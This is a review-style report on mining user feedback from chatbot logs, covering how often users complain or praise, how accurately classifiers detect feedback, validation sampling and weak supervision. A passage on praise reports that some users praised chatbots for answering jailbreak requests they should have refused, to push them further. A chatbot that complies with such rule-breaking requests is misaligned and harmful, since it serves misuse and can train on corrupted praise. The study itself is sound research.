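Labelling errors also skew these estimates, in opposite directions. Shi and colleagues' labelling model found only 48% of the messages that human annotators marked as dissatisfied. Correcting for its misses and false alarms would raise their estimate from about 7% of follow-up turns to about 12%. Don-Yehiya's extractor flags too much, reporting 134 cases of feedback in conversations where a person found 101. Scaling its LMSYS result down accordingly gives about 13%. The two corrected figures are close, but both corrections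 rest on small samples and the logs are different, so some of the agreement may be luck.

Shi's correction is especially shaky because the 50 conversations they checked, though described as a random sample, were unlike the rest of the log. The accuracy, precision and recall they report are only possible if about 30% of the checked messages expressed dissatisfaction and the model flagged about 17%. It flagged 4% in the log as a whole. The checked conversations were also more than twice as long as the average, at over ten utterances each. The model's recall on this sample may not hold for ordinary conversations.

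The sample can change the result even when the definition and the labeller stay the same. Don-Yehiya's extractor flagged 45% of the first 1,000 multi-turn LMSYS conversations but only 34% of all of them. The 223 hand-labelled conversations also came from the start of the log, so they too may be unusually rich in feedback.

Liu's 92% for WildChat is the hardest figure to explain, and it should not be used as an estimate for WildChat, because 34 conversations are too few to outweigh the other evidence. Length can't be the main reason for the high figure. Feedback is more common late in a conversation, and these conversations averaged 5.3 follow-up turns, compared with about 2.7 in Jin's data, but 30 of the 34 users gave feedback in their first follow-up turn. Liu and colleagues used Don-Yehiya's categories, so the written definition wasn't the reason either, but they may have applied it generously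 or drawn an odd sample. Their total for the LMSYS conversations was close to Don-Yehiya's, which suggests that the sample was the reason, although the earlier labels for those conversations were public.

Users probably react explicitly to the previous response in 10 to 20% of follow-up turns. The share is closer to 45% if you count every request that reworks or extends an earlier one. Two-thirds of LMSYS conversations have no follow-up turn, so Don-Yehiya's extractor found feedback in only about 12% of all conversations in that log.

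### Long conversations and rare praise

Mined feedback comes disproportionately from long conversations. In LMSYS, conversations where the extractor found feedback averaged 5.5 turns, compared with about four for all multi-turn conversations. This is partly because more turns give a user more chances to react. A poor response may also prolong a conversation, because the user has to ask again.

Jin and colleagues report that re-attempts with feedback make up 83% of user messages after the fifth turn. That figure is probably too high, because a labelling model that sees only the first request and the current message can mistake ten turns spent developing one story for ten attempts at the same task. Still, Liu's hand labels show the same tendency, with feedback marked in 85 of 86 WildChat turns from the fifth onwards.

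Praise is rare by almost every count. Unlike the estimates for feedback in general, those for praise agree quite well:

- Peng and colleagues found it in 1% of WildChat follow-up turns.
- Jin and colleagues found it in 1.7%.
- Don-Yehiya's extractor found it in about 1% of LMSYS follow-up turns, and found roughly 15 times as many complaints.
- Shi's figures imply about 0.9%, counting only the two criteria for thanks and praise.

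The agreement makes sense because people usually praise a chatbot in a few recognisable words, such as "great" or "thank you". Complaints vary more and are harder to distinguish from new requests.

Positive feedback is less rare when the definition covers more than explicit praise. On the same log, Peng's labelling model classed about one in eighteen reactions as positive with three categories, and about one in four with the five satisfaction levels, which include Positive Engagement. A developer can therefore get more positive examples by loosening the definition, but most of the additional ones won't be from users who said the response was good.

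Don-Yehiya and colleagues suggest that users complain more than they praise because correcting a chatbot may get them a better answer, while thanking it gets them nothing. The ratio of complaints to praise is therefore a poor measure of how good the responses were, since a chatbot that satisfied most of its users could still receive many more complaints than compliments.

### Praise for breaking the rules

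The few users who praise a response are not representative. Liu and colleagues used Perspective API, an automatic tool for rating toxic language, to score prompts that drew praise, prompts that drew complaints, and randomly chosen prompts, taking 1,000 of each from both logs. In both logs, the prompts that drew praise were slightly more toxic than the random ones. The researchers read some of the conversations and found that users tended to praise the chatbot for answering requests it should have refused.

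They also scored the prompts on seven criteria, including specificity, creativity and technical accuracy. In LMSYS, prompts that drew praise had the lowest average score, 0.18, compared with 0.23 for those that drew complaints and 0.31 for random prompts. Many of the prompts that drew praise came from people trying to "jailbreak" the model, or make it break its own rules. Some of these users praised a response to encourage the model to go further, so their praise was not an assessment of quality.

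In WildChat, by contrast, the prompts that drew praise had the highest average score, but only because they averaged 0.55 for creativity, compared with 0.24 for random prompts. They scored lower than random prompts on specificity, domain knowledge and technical accuracy. So a collection of praised WildChat responses would contain a lot of fiction and relatively little technical work.

These comparisons are less precise than they look because Liu and colleagues used a classifier to identify praise. In their test, only 26% of the turns it flagged as praise were praise, so most of the "praised" prompts in the comparison may have drawn some other reaction. Such errors would normally make a real difference look smaller, but they could also create a false one if the classifier makes more mistakes on certain topics. The jailbreaking cases are better supported because the researchers read them, though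 they don't report how many there were.

Small hand-labelled samples can miss this problem. Don-Yehiya and colleagues removed offensive conversations before labelling and were left with nine cases of praise, but their automatic extraction covered the whole log.

Complaints can be skewed in the opposite way when users object to a chatbot rightly refusing a request, but this is uncommon. Liu and colleagues found that refusals made up less than 3% of responses in both logs and were about equally common before praise, complaints and random follow-up turns. Peng and colleagues looked for complaints about justified refusals and corrected only 572 labels in a dataset of about 186,000 examples. These rare errors can still do damage because they are concentrated on requests that a chatbot should refuse.

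### What silence means

Users don't comment on most responses, but that doesn't necessarily mean they were happy with them. Jin and colleagues point out that satisfied users often just leave, which is one reason praise is rare. Dissatisfied users can leave too, and the log looks the same in both cases.

Don-Yehiya and colleagues cite an earlier analysis of 100 conversations with the self-feeding chatbot of 2019, in which annotators marked 48 errors by the chatbot but only 11 cases of user feedback. Even if each of the 11 responded to a different error, users said nothing about at least 37 of the 48, or 77%. The users were crowdworkers making small talk, so they had little reason to care about a wrong answer. Someone whose program won't run is more likely to complain, but may also fix the program without telling the chatbot.

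Don-Yehiya and colleagues use the same data to argue that feedback is becoming more common. They found 92 cases of negative feedback in their 223 LMSYS conversations, or about 41 per 100, compared with 11 per 100 in 2019. They think people now expect more of chatbots and talk to them more naturally. That is plausible, but the 2019 conversations were paid small talk, while LMSYS users came with their own questions, so the difference may reflect the purpose of the conversations rather than a change over time. Both they and Jin's group expect users to give more feedback once they know that models learn from it. If so, some users will presumably give feedback to influence the model, as the jailbreakers already do.

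Silence after a response could be a useful signal only when combined with other evidence of quality, such as whether the code runs. Without that evidence, the safest choice is to leave the response unlabelled, although the remaining examples then come only from people who replied.

### Personal and general feedback

A user's complaint can be sincere and clear but not apply to anyone else. *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect* (Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend, 2026) gives the example of a user who wants a pasta recipe made vegan. That doesn't mean every pasta recipe should be vegan.

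One study extracted negative feedback from the English conversations in ShareLM, a collection of public conversation datasets, to estimate how much of it was general, meaning that it would improve the answer for every user who asked the same question. Feedback about factual errors, faulty logic, safety problems or missing crucial information counted as general, but feedback about matters of taste or one user's specific needs did not. Gemini 3 Flash classified 47.9% of the feedback as general.

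A human annotator reviewed 165 of the model's verdicts and considered 86.1% correct and 7.3% incorrect. The annotator didn't know enough about the subject to judge the other 6.7%. This is a good result, but the annotator saw the model's verdict and reasoning first, and people are more likely to accept a plausible argument than to reach its conclusion independently. The check also doesn't establish that the 52.1% the filter rejected were matters of taste. The extractor sometimes mistakes a new request for feedback, and the filter would probably reject many of those mistakes too.

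The share of feedback that reflects personal preference also depends on how strictly researchers define feedback. Peng and colleagues told their labelling model to look for explicit criticism. They then checked about 1,000 WildChat reactions, roughly half of them negative, and discarded any complaint that either of two readers considered a personal preference. They kept 948 reactions, so they rejected only about one complaint in ten. Don-Yehiya and colleagues also counted rephrased requests and requests for clarification, which more often reflect personal preference.

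Personal preferences matter more when users are divided, as they are on some questions. Jin and colleagues had a language model infer the preferences of 5,000 WildChat users from their past messages. It concluded that 36% wanted concise responses, 50% wanted long, informative ones, and the rest had no clear preference. Following "make it shorter" for all users would therefore suit many of them but go against the preferences of even more.

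## How accurately can a classifier find the feedback?

Language models that search chat logs for feedback miss many of the cases that people mark, and often flag turns that contain none. On full conversations, published precision ranges from 0.28 to 0.92 and recall from 0.27 to 0.74. Much of this spread comes from differences in what each research group counted as feedback and how it built its test, so the figures can't be used to rank the models.

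### Trained dialogue-act classifiers

The older approach is to train a classifier on utterances that people have labelled. The standard test is Switchboard, the collection of telephone calls with 42 dialogue acts. In 2000, a classifier built by Stolcke and colleagues labelled 71% of the utterances correctly from transcripts, compared with 84% for human labellers. Neural networks have since reached about 80 to 83%.

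A classifier's overall accuracy is a poor guide to how well it will find feedback in a chat log. Plain statements and murmurs such as "uh-huh" make up more than half of the utterances in Switchboard, so a classifier can score well overall while doing badly on rarer acts such as disagreement. Accuracy also depends on how finely the categories are divided. Classifiers reach about 90% on a well-known set of recorded research meetings, but they usually choose between only five broad classes there. Moving a classifier from phone calls to chat logs, which contain pasted code and long instructions, normally requires labelling new training data.

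Many of these classifiers also use the preceding utterances. *The Influence of Context on Dialogue Act Recognition* found that the dialogue acts of those utterances usually help more than their words. But in a new log nobody has labelled the preceding utterances, so the classifier must rely on its own predictions. A mistake about one utterance can then cause a mistake about the next, and some of the benefit disappears.

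### Language models with written instructions

Researchers who mine chat logs usually give a general-purpose language model a conversation and a list of categories and ask it to label the user's messages, rather than training a classifier. Three groups have compared these labels with hand labels and published both precision and recall.

| | Model | What it had to find | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
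| Don-Yehiya and colleagues | Mixtral-8x7B | The words containing feedback | 0.43 | 0.58 |
| Don-Yehiya and colleagues | Mixtral-8x7B | The same, with the right category | 0.28 | 0.38 |
| Liu and colleagues, new instructions | GPT-4o-mini | Turns with feedback | 0.61 | 0.36 |
| Liu and colleagues, older instructions | GPT-4o-mini | Turns with feedback | 0.76 | 0.27 |
| Shi and colleagues | GPT-4o | Satisfaction | 0.73 | 0.74 |
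| Shi and colleagues | GPT-4o | Dissatisfaction | 0.83 | 0.48 |

Don-Yehiya and colleagues set the hardest task, because Mixtral had to copy out the exact words that contained the feedback. They counted a passage as correct if it lay inside a passage that a person had marked and was at least half as long as that passage. The person marked 101 passages. Mixtral returned 134, of which 58 were correct, and it chose the right category for only 38 of those 58. It never used Make Aware without Correction, the category for users who say only that a response is wrong, although the person found 13 such cases. But it never confused praise with criticism.

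The group gives error margins of 0.05 for precision and 0.06 for recall. These appear to be single standard errors, so the true values could easily be 0.10 higher or lower.

Some of Mixtral's false alarms are debatable. One user expressed interest in how the chatbot worked, got a general answer, and then asked, "Can I make you on my own computer?" Mixtral labelled this a request for clarification, which counts as criticism, but the human annotator considered it a new request. Disagreement over follow-up questions is familiar, and a looser definition of feedback would have raised Mixtral's precision.

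The classifier's accuracy depended heavily on its instructions. When Don-Yehiya and colleagues removed the categories and asked only for signs of satisfaction or dissatisfaction, Mixtral returned 693 passages, and none matched the hand labels. Many were the user's opening request, which can't be a reaction to anything. Cutting the list to two categories, rephrasing and praise, didn't help, because Mixtral added new ones such as "Asking for Assistance". The researchers also had it rate its confidence from 1 to 5 so they could discard doubtful cases, but it rated more than 96% of all cases a 5. Mixtral dates from 2023, and newer models follow instructions much better, so these failures may not recur. The confidence results are still a good reason to check a model's ratings against hand labels before filtering by them.

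Shi and colleagues had people label 50 WildChat conversations. GPT-4o's kappa with the final labels was 0.69 for satisfaction and 0.50 for dissatisfaction, nearly as high as the agreement between two annotators. This comparison slightly favors the model. The annotators settled their disagreements by discussion to produce the final labels, so each of them would probably have agreed with those labels more than with another annotator.

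The group also reports 82% accuracy for dissatisfaction. A program that never flagged anything would have scored about 70% on this sample, so the recall of 0.48 is more informative.

Peng and colleagues read 200 of the follow-up turns that gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI, had labelled. They describe its accuracy on praise and criticism as high but give no figure. If they drew the 200 at random, the sample would have contained about 34 negative turns and only two positive ones, since the model had classed 1% of turns as positive. They also checked 100 examples from their finished dataset and saw little noise. But even if they had found no errors, the error rate could still be 3%, which would be about 5,600 wrong labels in a dataset of 186,000.

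### A test that doesn't add up

Liu and colleagues had the most thorough hand labels, covering every follow-up turn in 108 conversations. They compared their own instructions, which include worked examples, with those of Don-Yehiya and colleagues, using GPT-4o-mini for both. But something is wrong with the published scores. The percentages in their appendix correspond to the following numbers of turns.

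| | New instructions | Older instructions |
|---|---|---|
| Feedback, flagged | 66 | 57 |
| Feedback, missed | 118 | 154 |
| No feedback, flagged | 42 | 18 |
| No feedback, not flagged | 48 | 22 |
| Total | 274 | 251 |
| Share of turns with feedback | 67% | 84% |
| Accuracy | 42% | 31% |

Both columns should describe the same turns, but their totals and their shares of turns with feedback differ. Neither total matches the 327 hand-labeled turns, of which 271 (83%) were labeled as containing feedback. The results for the two sets of instructions therefore can't be compared directly.

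The accuracies are also very low for a test in which most turns contain feedback. Answering "feedback" every time would have scored 67% in the first column and 84% in the second. The turns that GPT-4o-mini flagged were less likely to contain feedback than the turns it didn't flag. With the new instructions, 61% of the flagged turns contained feedback, compared with 71% of the unflagged ones. It is more likely that the scoring program matched some labels to the wrong turns than that the model did worse than a coin toss.

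Other tables in the appendix score praise, criticism and neutral turns separately, but are also inconsistent. The averages for the new instructions imply that only about a quarter of the turns contained feedback. The averages for the older instructions fit the hand labels only if someone swapped precision and recall. The 26% precision for praise comes from these tables, so it is doubtful.

A simpler test in the same paper is more convincing. Liu and colleagues used short excerpts in which the last message was always feedback. Of the 107 feedback messages, GPT-4o-mini recognised 74 (69%) with the new instructions and 48 (45%) with the older ones. This is decent evidence that it finds more feedback with the new instructions, but little evidence about false alarms, because the researchers chose excerpts that contained feedback. The reported accuracies, 81% and 41%, exaggerate the improvement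 because the 81% includes credit for 68 turns without feedback, which the 41% leaves out.

### Tests from 2026

Newer models seem to produce far fewer false alarms. In *Signals, Evidence, and Context*, Biswas and Lin (2026) used Qwen3-30B-A3B, an open model from Alibaba, to sort 489,283 user replies from ShareChat and WildChat into four groups: accepting the answer, checking it ("What is your source?"), challenging it, and everything else. A reviewer then judged 650 of the replies without seeing the model's labels. Precision was 0.92 for challenges, 0.89 for checks, 0.81 for acceptance and 0.92 for the rest.

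These scores aren't directly comparable with Mixtral's 0.43 because the model had to label a whole message instead of finding a passage, and the categories don't show whether the answer was bad. Only one person reviewed the labels, and a second reader might have distinguished checking from challenging differently.

Biswas and Lin say that their audit can't measure recall, because they picked replies by the label the model had given them and recorded only whether that label was right. Their figures do allow a rough range, though. The model labelled about 106,000 replies as checks or challenges, and roughly 96,000 of those labels were correct. It labelled about 263,000 replies as accepting, with 19% of those labels wrong, and gave other labels to about 121,000, with 8% wrong. The model therefore missed between zero and about 60,000 checks or challenges, depending on how many of those errors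 were really checks or challenges, which puts its recall between around 0.6 and 1. Biswas and Lin could have narrowed this range by reporting the correct label for each error.

All of these tests measure whether a model agrees with outside readers. *Beyond Fluent Responses* (Saito, Numaya and colleagues, 2026) instead used labels from the users themselves, who had marked the responses that dissatisfied them in their own ChatGPT conversations. The researchers counted a message as dissatisfied if it came right after a marked response. Of the 824 English messages they took from 107 conversations, 147 (17.8%) met this definition.

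The researchers evaluated classifiers by the area under the precision–recall curve. A classifier gives each message a score, and the researchers lower the threshold for flagging step by step, recording precision and recall each time. The area under the curve is roughly the average precision over all levels of recall. Random scores would give 17.8% here, and perfect ones 100%.

| What the classifier read | BERT-small | GPT-5.1 | Outlier detector |
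|---|---|---|---|
| The user's message | 33.1 | 25.9 | 20.0 |
| The chatbot's response | 32.0 | 20.3 | 26.2 |
| Both | 33.0 | 19.9 | 27.5 |
| The user's message and their previous one | 33.2 | 23.7 | 32.8 |

BERT-small is a small, older type of language model, which the researchers trained on about 500 of the messages. The outlier detector, the best of several they tried, looks for messages unlike the others. BERT-small beat GPT-5.1 with every kind of input, and the outlier detector did so except when it read only the user's message. The comparison isn't quite fair, because GPT-5.1 could answer only yes or no, which gives it a single point on the curve, and the researchers told it to flag anyone who *might* be dissatisfied. BERT-small had also trained on other messages from the test conversations. It did almost as well from the chatbot's response alone as from the user's reply, so it may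 have learned which responses tend to disappoint people rather than how people react to them.

Even the best scores are low, and some of the examples show why. One user asked for "10 more" unusual uses for a brick and then for "5 more". They had marked the response in between as dissatisfying, but nothing in the text showed it. A Japanese user clearly corrected the chatbot ("No, that's the one currently airing") but hadn't marked the response as dissatisfying. In another 50 English conversations, the user left straight after the response they disliked, so there was no message to classify.

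A classifier that is good at finding written criticism can therefore still be bad at finding unhappy users. Written criticism is usually more useful for test tasks and training signals because it identifies something to fix. But developers can't use a classifier tested only against outside readers' judgments to measure how many users were satisfied.

Wang, Zhu and Ning (2026), in *Towards Proactive Detection of User-Side Implicit Conflicts in Human–LLM Dialogue*, tested 16 models on a distinction that feedback miners also need: whether users, in a new message, keep to their earlier requests, openly revise them, or contradict them without saying so. In one example of a hidden conflict, a user planning a family trip later asks for a wine-pairing dinner and a late-night jazz show. The models recognised only 25% of the hidden conflicts on average, most often mistaking the rest for ordinary continuations.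 Kimi K2.6 did best with 53%, while Claude Opus 4.8 found 40% and GPT-5.5 found 12%.

This test requires a comparison similar to the one for "make it vegan", where a labeller must check the new message against everything the user asked for before. But it doesn't test feedback detection, and it appears to contain only about 60 hidden conflicts. Training helped a lot. On a larger version of the test, a model with only 4 billion parameters, trained on 2,487 synthetic examples, did better than Claude Opus 4.8.

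### Why rare replies are hard to find

Precision depends on how common the feedback is, as well as on the classifier. Let π be the share of turns that contain feedback, *R* the recall, and *F* the false-positive rate, meaning the share of turns *without* feedback that the classifier flags. Then

precision = π*R* / (π*R* + (1 − π)*F*).

Suppose a classifier has a recall of 0.60 and a false-positive rate of 0.10, and 18% of turns contain feedback. Out of 10,000 turns, 1,800 contain feedback and the classifier finds 1,080 of them. It also flags 820 of the other 8,200. Its precision is 1,080 out of 1,900, or about 57%.

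Now suppose the same classifier is used to detect praise, which occurs in about 1% of turns. In 10,000 turns, it finds 60 of the 100 cases but also flags 990 of the other 9,900 turns, so its precision is about 6%. The next table gives the precision for other false-positive rates, with recall still at 0.60.

| Share of turns with feedback | *F* = 0.10 | *F* = 0.02 | *F* = 0.005 |
|---|---|---|---|
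| 45% | 83% | 96% | 99% |
| 18% | 57% | 87% | 96% |
| 1% | 6% | 23% | 55% |

To reach 90% precision, the classifier would need a false-positive rate of about 1.5% for feedback in general and 0.07% for praise. This is less difficult than it sounds, because most praise uses a few recognisable words and a classifier is unlikely to mistake 10% of other messages for it. But even a small false-positive rate can produce more false positives than there are real cases.

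*How People Use ChatGPT* (2026) used a classifier for a related task, sorting conversations by whether the user was asking for information, getting something done or expressing themselves. Against 194 hand labels, recall for the last group was 0.78 but precision was only 0.35. The classifier therefore reported more than twice as many of these conversations as there were, and the paper treats the classifier's count as an upper bound.

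The same problem affects Shi's precision of 0.83 for dissatisfaction. In the 50 conversations they checked, GPT-4o wrongly flagged about 4% of the messages that were not dissatisfied. It flagged 4.4% of all messages in the log. If its false-positive rate had stayed the same, nearly everything it flagged there would be a false alarm. The rate was probably lower in ordinary conversations, but there is no reason to think that precision stayed at 0.83 when flagged messages were about four times rarer. The corrected estimate of 12% for feedback in that log relies on a precision of 0.83, so it may be much too high.

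A second classifier can help by rechecking only the turns that the first one flagged, where feedback is much more common. If the second classifier had the same error rates as the first and made its mistakes independently, precision would rise from 57% to 89% for general feedback and from 6% to 27% for praise, while recall would fall from 0.60 to 0.36. In practice the gain would be smaller, because two language models tend to misclassify the same ambiguous messages.

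### Checking a classifier with a random sample

The most reliable way to measure a classifier's performance on a log is to label a random sample of the log's follow-up turns by hand and compare those labels with the classifier's. The comparison gives the recall, the false-positive rate and the precision. The labellers should see the full conversation but not the classifier's answer, which could sway them. The sample must include turns that the classifier did not flag, because any feedback it missed will be among them.

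The sample also gives a direct estimate of how common feedback is. A second estimate combines it with the classifier's output on the whole log. If the classifier flags a share *q* of all turns, then *q* = π*R* + (1 − π)*F*, and solving for π gives

π = (*q* − *F*) / (*R* − *F*).

With the rates above and 19% of turns flagged, the corrected share is (0.19 − 0.10) / (0.60 − 0.10) = 0.18. Epidemiologists use the same correction to estimate how common a disease is from an imperfect test. The correction becomes unreliable when most of the turns the classifier flags are false alarms. With praise in 1% of turns, the classifier would flag 10.5% of turns. A sample of 1,000 turns would measure the false-positive rate only to within about 2 percentage points, so the corrected share could be anywhere from zero to about 5%.

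How large the sample must be depends mainly on how many feedback turns it contains. To measure recall *R* within a margin *m*, with 95% confidence, it needs about

1.96² × *R*(1 − *R*) / *m*²

of them. For a recall of about 0.60 and a margin of 0.05, that is about 370. If 18% of turns contain feedback, someone has to label about 2,050 turns, which is a few days' work. For praise at 1%, they would have to label about 37,000.

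The published tests are much smaller. Don-Yehiya and colleagues had 101 cases of feedback. Shi and colleagues had about 150 dissatisfied messages in their sample, enough to measure recall within roughly 0.08. The real margins are wider because messages from the same conversation resemble each other. For example, if a sample contains four turns from each conversation and the correlation between them is 0.2, it needs 1.6 times as many turns to give the same precision as a sample of independent turns.

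Sampling unevenly requires less labelling when the replies of interest are rare. A researcher can label many of the turns that the classifier flagged and fewer of those it didn't, then weight each labelled turn by the number of turns it represents. This quickly gives a good estimate of precision. Recall is still hard to estimate because misses are rare among the unflagged turns. In the praise example, 1,000 unflagged turns would contain only four or five misses. The researcher can use a keyword search or a second classifier to find the unflagged turns most likely to contain praise, and sample those more heavily. They still have to sample some of the remaining turns, or they would miss any praise that both methods overlook.

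Biswas and Lin compared three language models on the topic and purpose of 200 conversations and found kappas of 0.58 to 0.80, but they point out that comparing models doesn't replace a check by human labellers. Two models can agree because they make the same mistake, such as treating every follow-up question as a complaint.

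## Can rules and weak supervision replace hand labels?

Labels made by hand-written rules can help train a classifier, but they can't replace hand labels. In the most direct comparison, on emails, a set of hand labels trained a better classifier than a set of rule-made labels nine times as large, and using both worked better than using either alone. Researchers also need hand labels to test the classifier. No published study appears to have used the full method to find feedback in conversations with language models, so most of the evidence comes from related tasks.

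### From rules to a trained classifier

Weak supervision means training on labels made by combining several imperfect sources. In the programmatic version, which Ratner and colleagues introduced in 2016, these sources are small programs called labelling functions. *A Survey on Programmatic Weak Supervision* (Zhang, Hsieh and colleagues, 2022) describes the usual procedure:

1. Researchers write the labelling functions, usually after reading a small sample of the data. Each function takes an item, such as a user's reply, and either votes for a label or abstains. It can be a keyword search, an existing model or a question put to a language model.
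2. They run every function on every unlabelled item, which gives a table of votes.
3. A program called a label model estimates each function's accuracy from how often the functions agree, without seeing any true labels.
4. The label model combines the votes on each item into a probability for each label.
5. Researchers train an ordinary classifier on these probabilities. It can learn from words that no rule mentions, and it gives an answer even where every rule abstained.

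Guidelines for human labellers are a good source of rules. *Reading Between the Lines* (2025) includes guidelines for judging whether programmers were satisfied with an AI assistant's last response. "No, that's wrong" counts as dissatisfaction, and so does any message that the assistant answers with an apology. If the user only pastes in a new error message, the labeller marks the case as impossible to judge, which corresponds to a rule abstaining. The apology rule can catch complaints in unusual words, but an assistant may also apologise to a user who disputes a correct answer.

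### Three rules for finding complaints

Suppose a researcher writes three rules to decide whether a reply is a complaint. The keyword rule votes yes if the reply contains a phrase such as "that's wrong". The repeat rule votes yes if the reply nearly repeats the earlier request. The sentiment rule votes yes if an existing model scores the reply as negative. Otherwise, each rule votes no.

Let π be the share of replies that are complaints, and let *a*ⱼ be the accuracy of rule *j*, assumed to be the same for complaints and other replies. If the rules make their mistakes independently, then

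odds of a complaint = π / (1 − π) × (product of *a*ⱼ / (1 − *a*ⱼ) over the yes votes) × (product of (1 − *a*ⱼ) / *a*ⱼ over the no votes).

Rules that abstain drop out of the formula. Dividing the odds by one plus the odds gives the probability.

Let the keyword and repeat rules have an accuracy of 0.8 and the sentiment rule 0.6, and let 18% of replies be complaints. A user writes "that's wrong" and pastes in the original request again. The keyword and repeat rules vote yes, but the sentiment rule votes no because most of the text is neutral. The odds are

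(0.18 / 0.82) × 4 × 4 × (0.4 / 0.6) ≈ 2.34,

so the probability of a complaint is 2.34 / 3.34, or about 0.70.

The probability that a reply is a complaint depends heavily on π, the share of all replies that are complaints. The same votes would give a probability of 0.54 if π were 10% and 0.90 if it were 45%. Estimates of how common feedback is vary about that much depending on the definition, and researchers must supply π themselves to some label models.

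Estimating accuracies without true labels sounds impossible, but with three independent rules it takes only a little algebra. Let *c*ⱼ = 2*a*ⱼ − 1, which is 1 for a perfect rule and 0 for a coin toss. Let *m*ᵢⱼ be the share of replies on which rules *i* and *j* agree, minus the share on which they disagree. If their mistakes are independent, *m*ᵢⱼ = *c*ᵢ*c*ⱼ, and therefore

*c*₁ = √(*m*₁₂ *m*₁₃ / *m*₂₃).

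In the example, the keyword and repeat rules agree on 68% of replies, so *m*₁₂ = 0.36. Each agrees with the sentiment rule on 56%, so *m*₁₃ and *m*₂₃ are both 0.12. The formula gives *c*₁ = 0.6, which correctly puts the keyword rule's accuracy at 0.8. The same calculation gives 0.8 for the repeat rule and 0.6 for the sentiment rule.

FlyingSquid, one of the label models in the survey, works this way. Others search for the accuracies that make the observed votes most likely. All of them have to assume that the rules are mostly better than guessing, because rules with accuracies of 0.2, 0.2 and 0.4 would agree exactly as often as the rules in this example.

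### When rules share their mistakes

Now suppose the repeat rule is a copy of the keyword rule. Its vote adds no information, so only one factor of 4 belongs in the formula. The odds fall to 0.59 and the probability to about 0.37. The reply is now more likely not to be a complaint, although the votes haven't changed.

A label model that assumes independence does even worse than counting the copied vote twice. The two copies always agree, so *m*₁₂ = 1 and the formula gives both rules an accuracy of 100%. The label model would then assign a 100% probability to the reply being a complaint.

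Partial overlap also causes large errors. If two rules each have an accuracy of 0.8 and make mistakes independently, they are both wrong on 4% of replies. In the middle row of the table, they are both wrong on 12%, which means their mistakes have a correlation of 0.5.

| Keyword and repeat rules | Correct probability | Assuming independence, with the true accuracies | Assuming independence, with estimated accuracies |
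|---|---|---|---|
| Independent mistakes | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| Partly shared mistakes | 0.47 | 0.70 | 0.95 |
| One copies the other | 0.37 | 0.70 | 1.00 |

Rules can agree because they are right or because they have the same flaw, and researchers can't tell which from the votes alone. They can specify in the label model which rules overlap, or use a program to infer the overlap from the votes or the rules' source code. A simpler precaution is to merge similar rules into one before voting.

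This problem also arises when researchers ask one language model the same question in several ways. A model that mistakes "can I freeze it?" for a complaint will probably do so however they word the prompt, so five yes votes from it may be little better evidence than one.

Questions about different features of a message should overlap less. Smith, Fries and colleagues (2022), in *Language Models in the Loop*, tested this on existing sets of rules for three tasks. To find spam comments on YouTube, for example, they asked a model whether a comment told the reader to do something and whether it mentioned the writer's own channel. A yes counted as a vote for spam and a no usually as an abstention. They combined the votes with FlyingSquid, trained a classifier on the combined votes, and compared it with one trained on the answers to a single direct question. They scored two of the tasks by F1,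 the harmonic mean of precision and recall.

| Task | Hand-written rules | One question to T0++ | Several questions to T0++ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spam comments (accuracy) | 95% | 59% | 92% |
| Spam text messages (F1) | 92% | 83% | 92% |
| Married couples in news articles (F1) | 38% | 42% | 63% |

With three small versions of GPT-3, asking several questions beat asking one in only five of nine comparisons. Smith and colleagues found that pairs of questions led to the same mistake more often with these models than with T0++, an open model with 11 billion parameters. This fits the explanation that overlapping votes limit the gain from asking several questions, though the GPT-3 models were also less accurate to begin with. Current models would do much better with a single question, so asking several would now help less.

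### Emails labelled by what people did next

In *Learning with Weak Supervision for Email Intent Detection* (Shu, Mukherjee and colleagues, 2020), the rules relied on users' behaviour. The emails, 938,035 in total, came from the mailboxes of 279 employees. If someone replied to an email by sending an attachment, a rule labelled the original email a request for information. Another rule used calendar entries to find proposals for meetings, and a third used follow-up flags to find promises to do something. For each rule, three people read 100 emails that the rule had labelled and 100 that it had not.

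| Intent | Accuracy of the rule | Flagged emails with the intent | Unflagged emails with the intent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Request for information | 0.675 | 36% | 1% |
| Proposal for a meeting | 0.71 | 46% | 4% |
| Promise to do something | 0.63 | 31% | 5% |

Most flagged emails were false alarms, which these accuracies don't show. They also show little about how much the rules missed. The attachment rule flagged 8,100 emails, of which about 2,900 were probably requests. If 1% of the other 930,000 were also requests, the rule missed about three for every one it found. But that 1% is based on a single email, so the true number could be very different.

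Shu and colleagues then trained classifiers on hand labels, rule-made labels or both. Half of the test emails had the intent in question, so guessing would score 0.50. The next table shows their results averaged over the three intents and two types of neural network.

| Training labels | Accuracy when 10% of labels were made by hand | Accuracy when 1% were |
|---|---|---|
| Hand labels only | 0.65 | 0.56 |
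| Rule-made labels only | 0.58 | 0.58 |
| Both, simply mixed | 0.65 | 0.59 |
| Both, with corrections | 0.72 | 0.64 |

In the 10% column, between 474 and 1,800 hand labels did better than 4,270 to 16,200 rule-made ones, and simply mixing the two hardly helped. Rules alone beat hand labels alone only in the 1% column, with roughly 40 to 160 hand labels. The last row is the researchers' own system, Hydra, which uses the hand labels to estimate how often the rules make each kind of mistake and corrects the rule-made labels. It then adds the corrected labels to the training data gradually, starting with those that best fit what the network has already learned.

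### Search queries and chatbot requests

*ORCAS-I* (Alexander, Kusa and de Vries, 2022) used 20 rules to sort search-engine queries by purpose. A query containing "download" suggested that the user wanted to obtain something, and one starting with "how to" suggested that they wanted instructions. Some rules also used the address of the page the user clicked. The researchers tested the rules on 1,000 hand-labelled queries, on which two annotators had agreed with a kappa of 0.82.

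The rules put 78% of these queries in the correct category out of five. A majority vote did slightly better than a label model, with an average F1 of 0.77 against 0.75. The researchers then trained five classifiers on two million rule-labelled queries, and none clearly beat the rules. The best, the language model BERT, also scored 0.77.

BERT did beat the rules, 0.72 to 0.67, when neither could use the clicked address. Its training labels came from rules that had used the address, so it learned to predict from the query what the click would have shown. This is also useful for mined feedback, because a rule can judge a response from the user's reply, and a classifier trained on those labels can then judge new responses that have no reply yet.

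*An Approach for Auto Generation of Labeling Functions for Software Engineering Chatbots* (Alor, Abdellatif and colleagues, 2024) automates writing the rules, but it needs hand-labelled requests to learn from. The researchers gave their program a labelled 30% of each of four datasets. It looked for words and patterns typical of each kind of request, turned them into rules and discarded the inaccurate ones. The remaining rules then labelled more requests by majority vote, to train a chatbot's classifier.

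| Dataset | F1 of the rules | F1 of the classifier without rule-made labels | F1 with them |
|---|---|---|---|
| AskGit | 53% | 47% | 73% |
| MSA | 65% | 77% | 87% |
| Ask Ubuntu | 83% | 91% | 93% |
| Stack Overflow | 45% | 61% | 56% |

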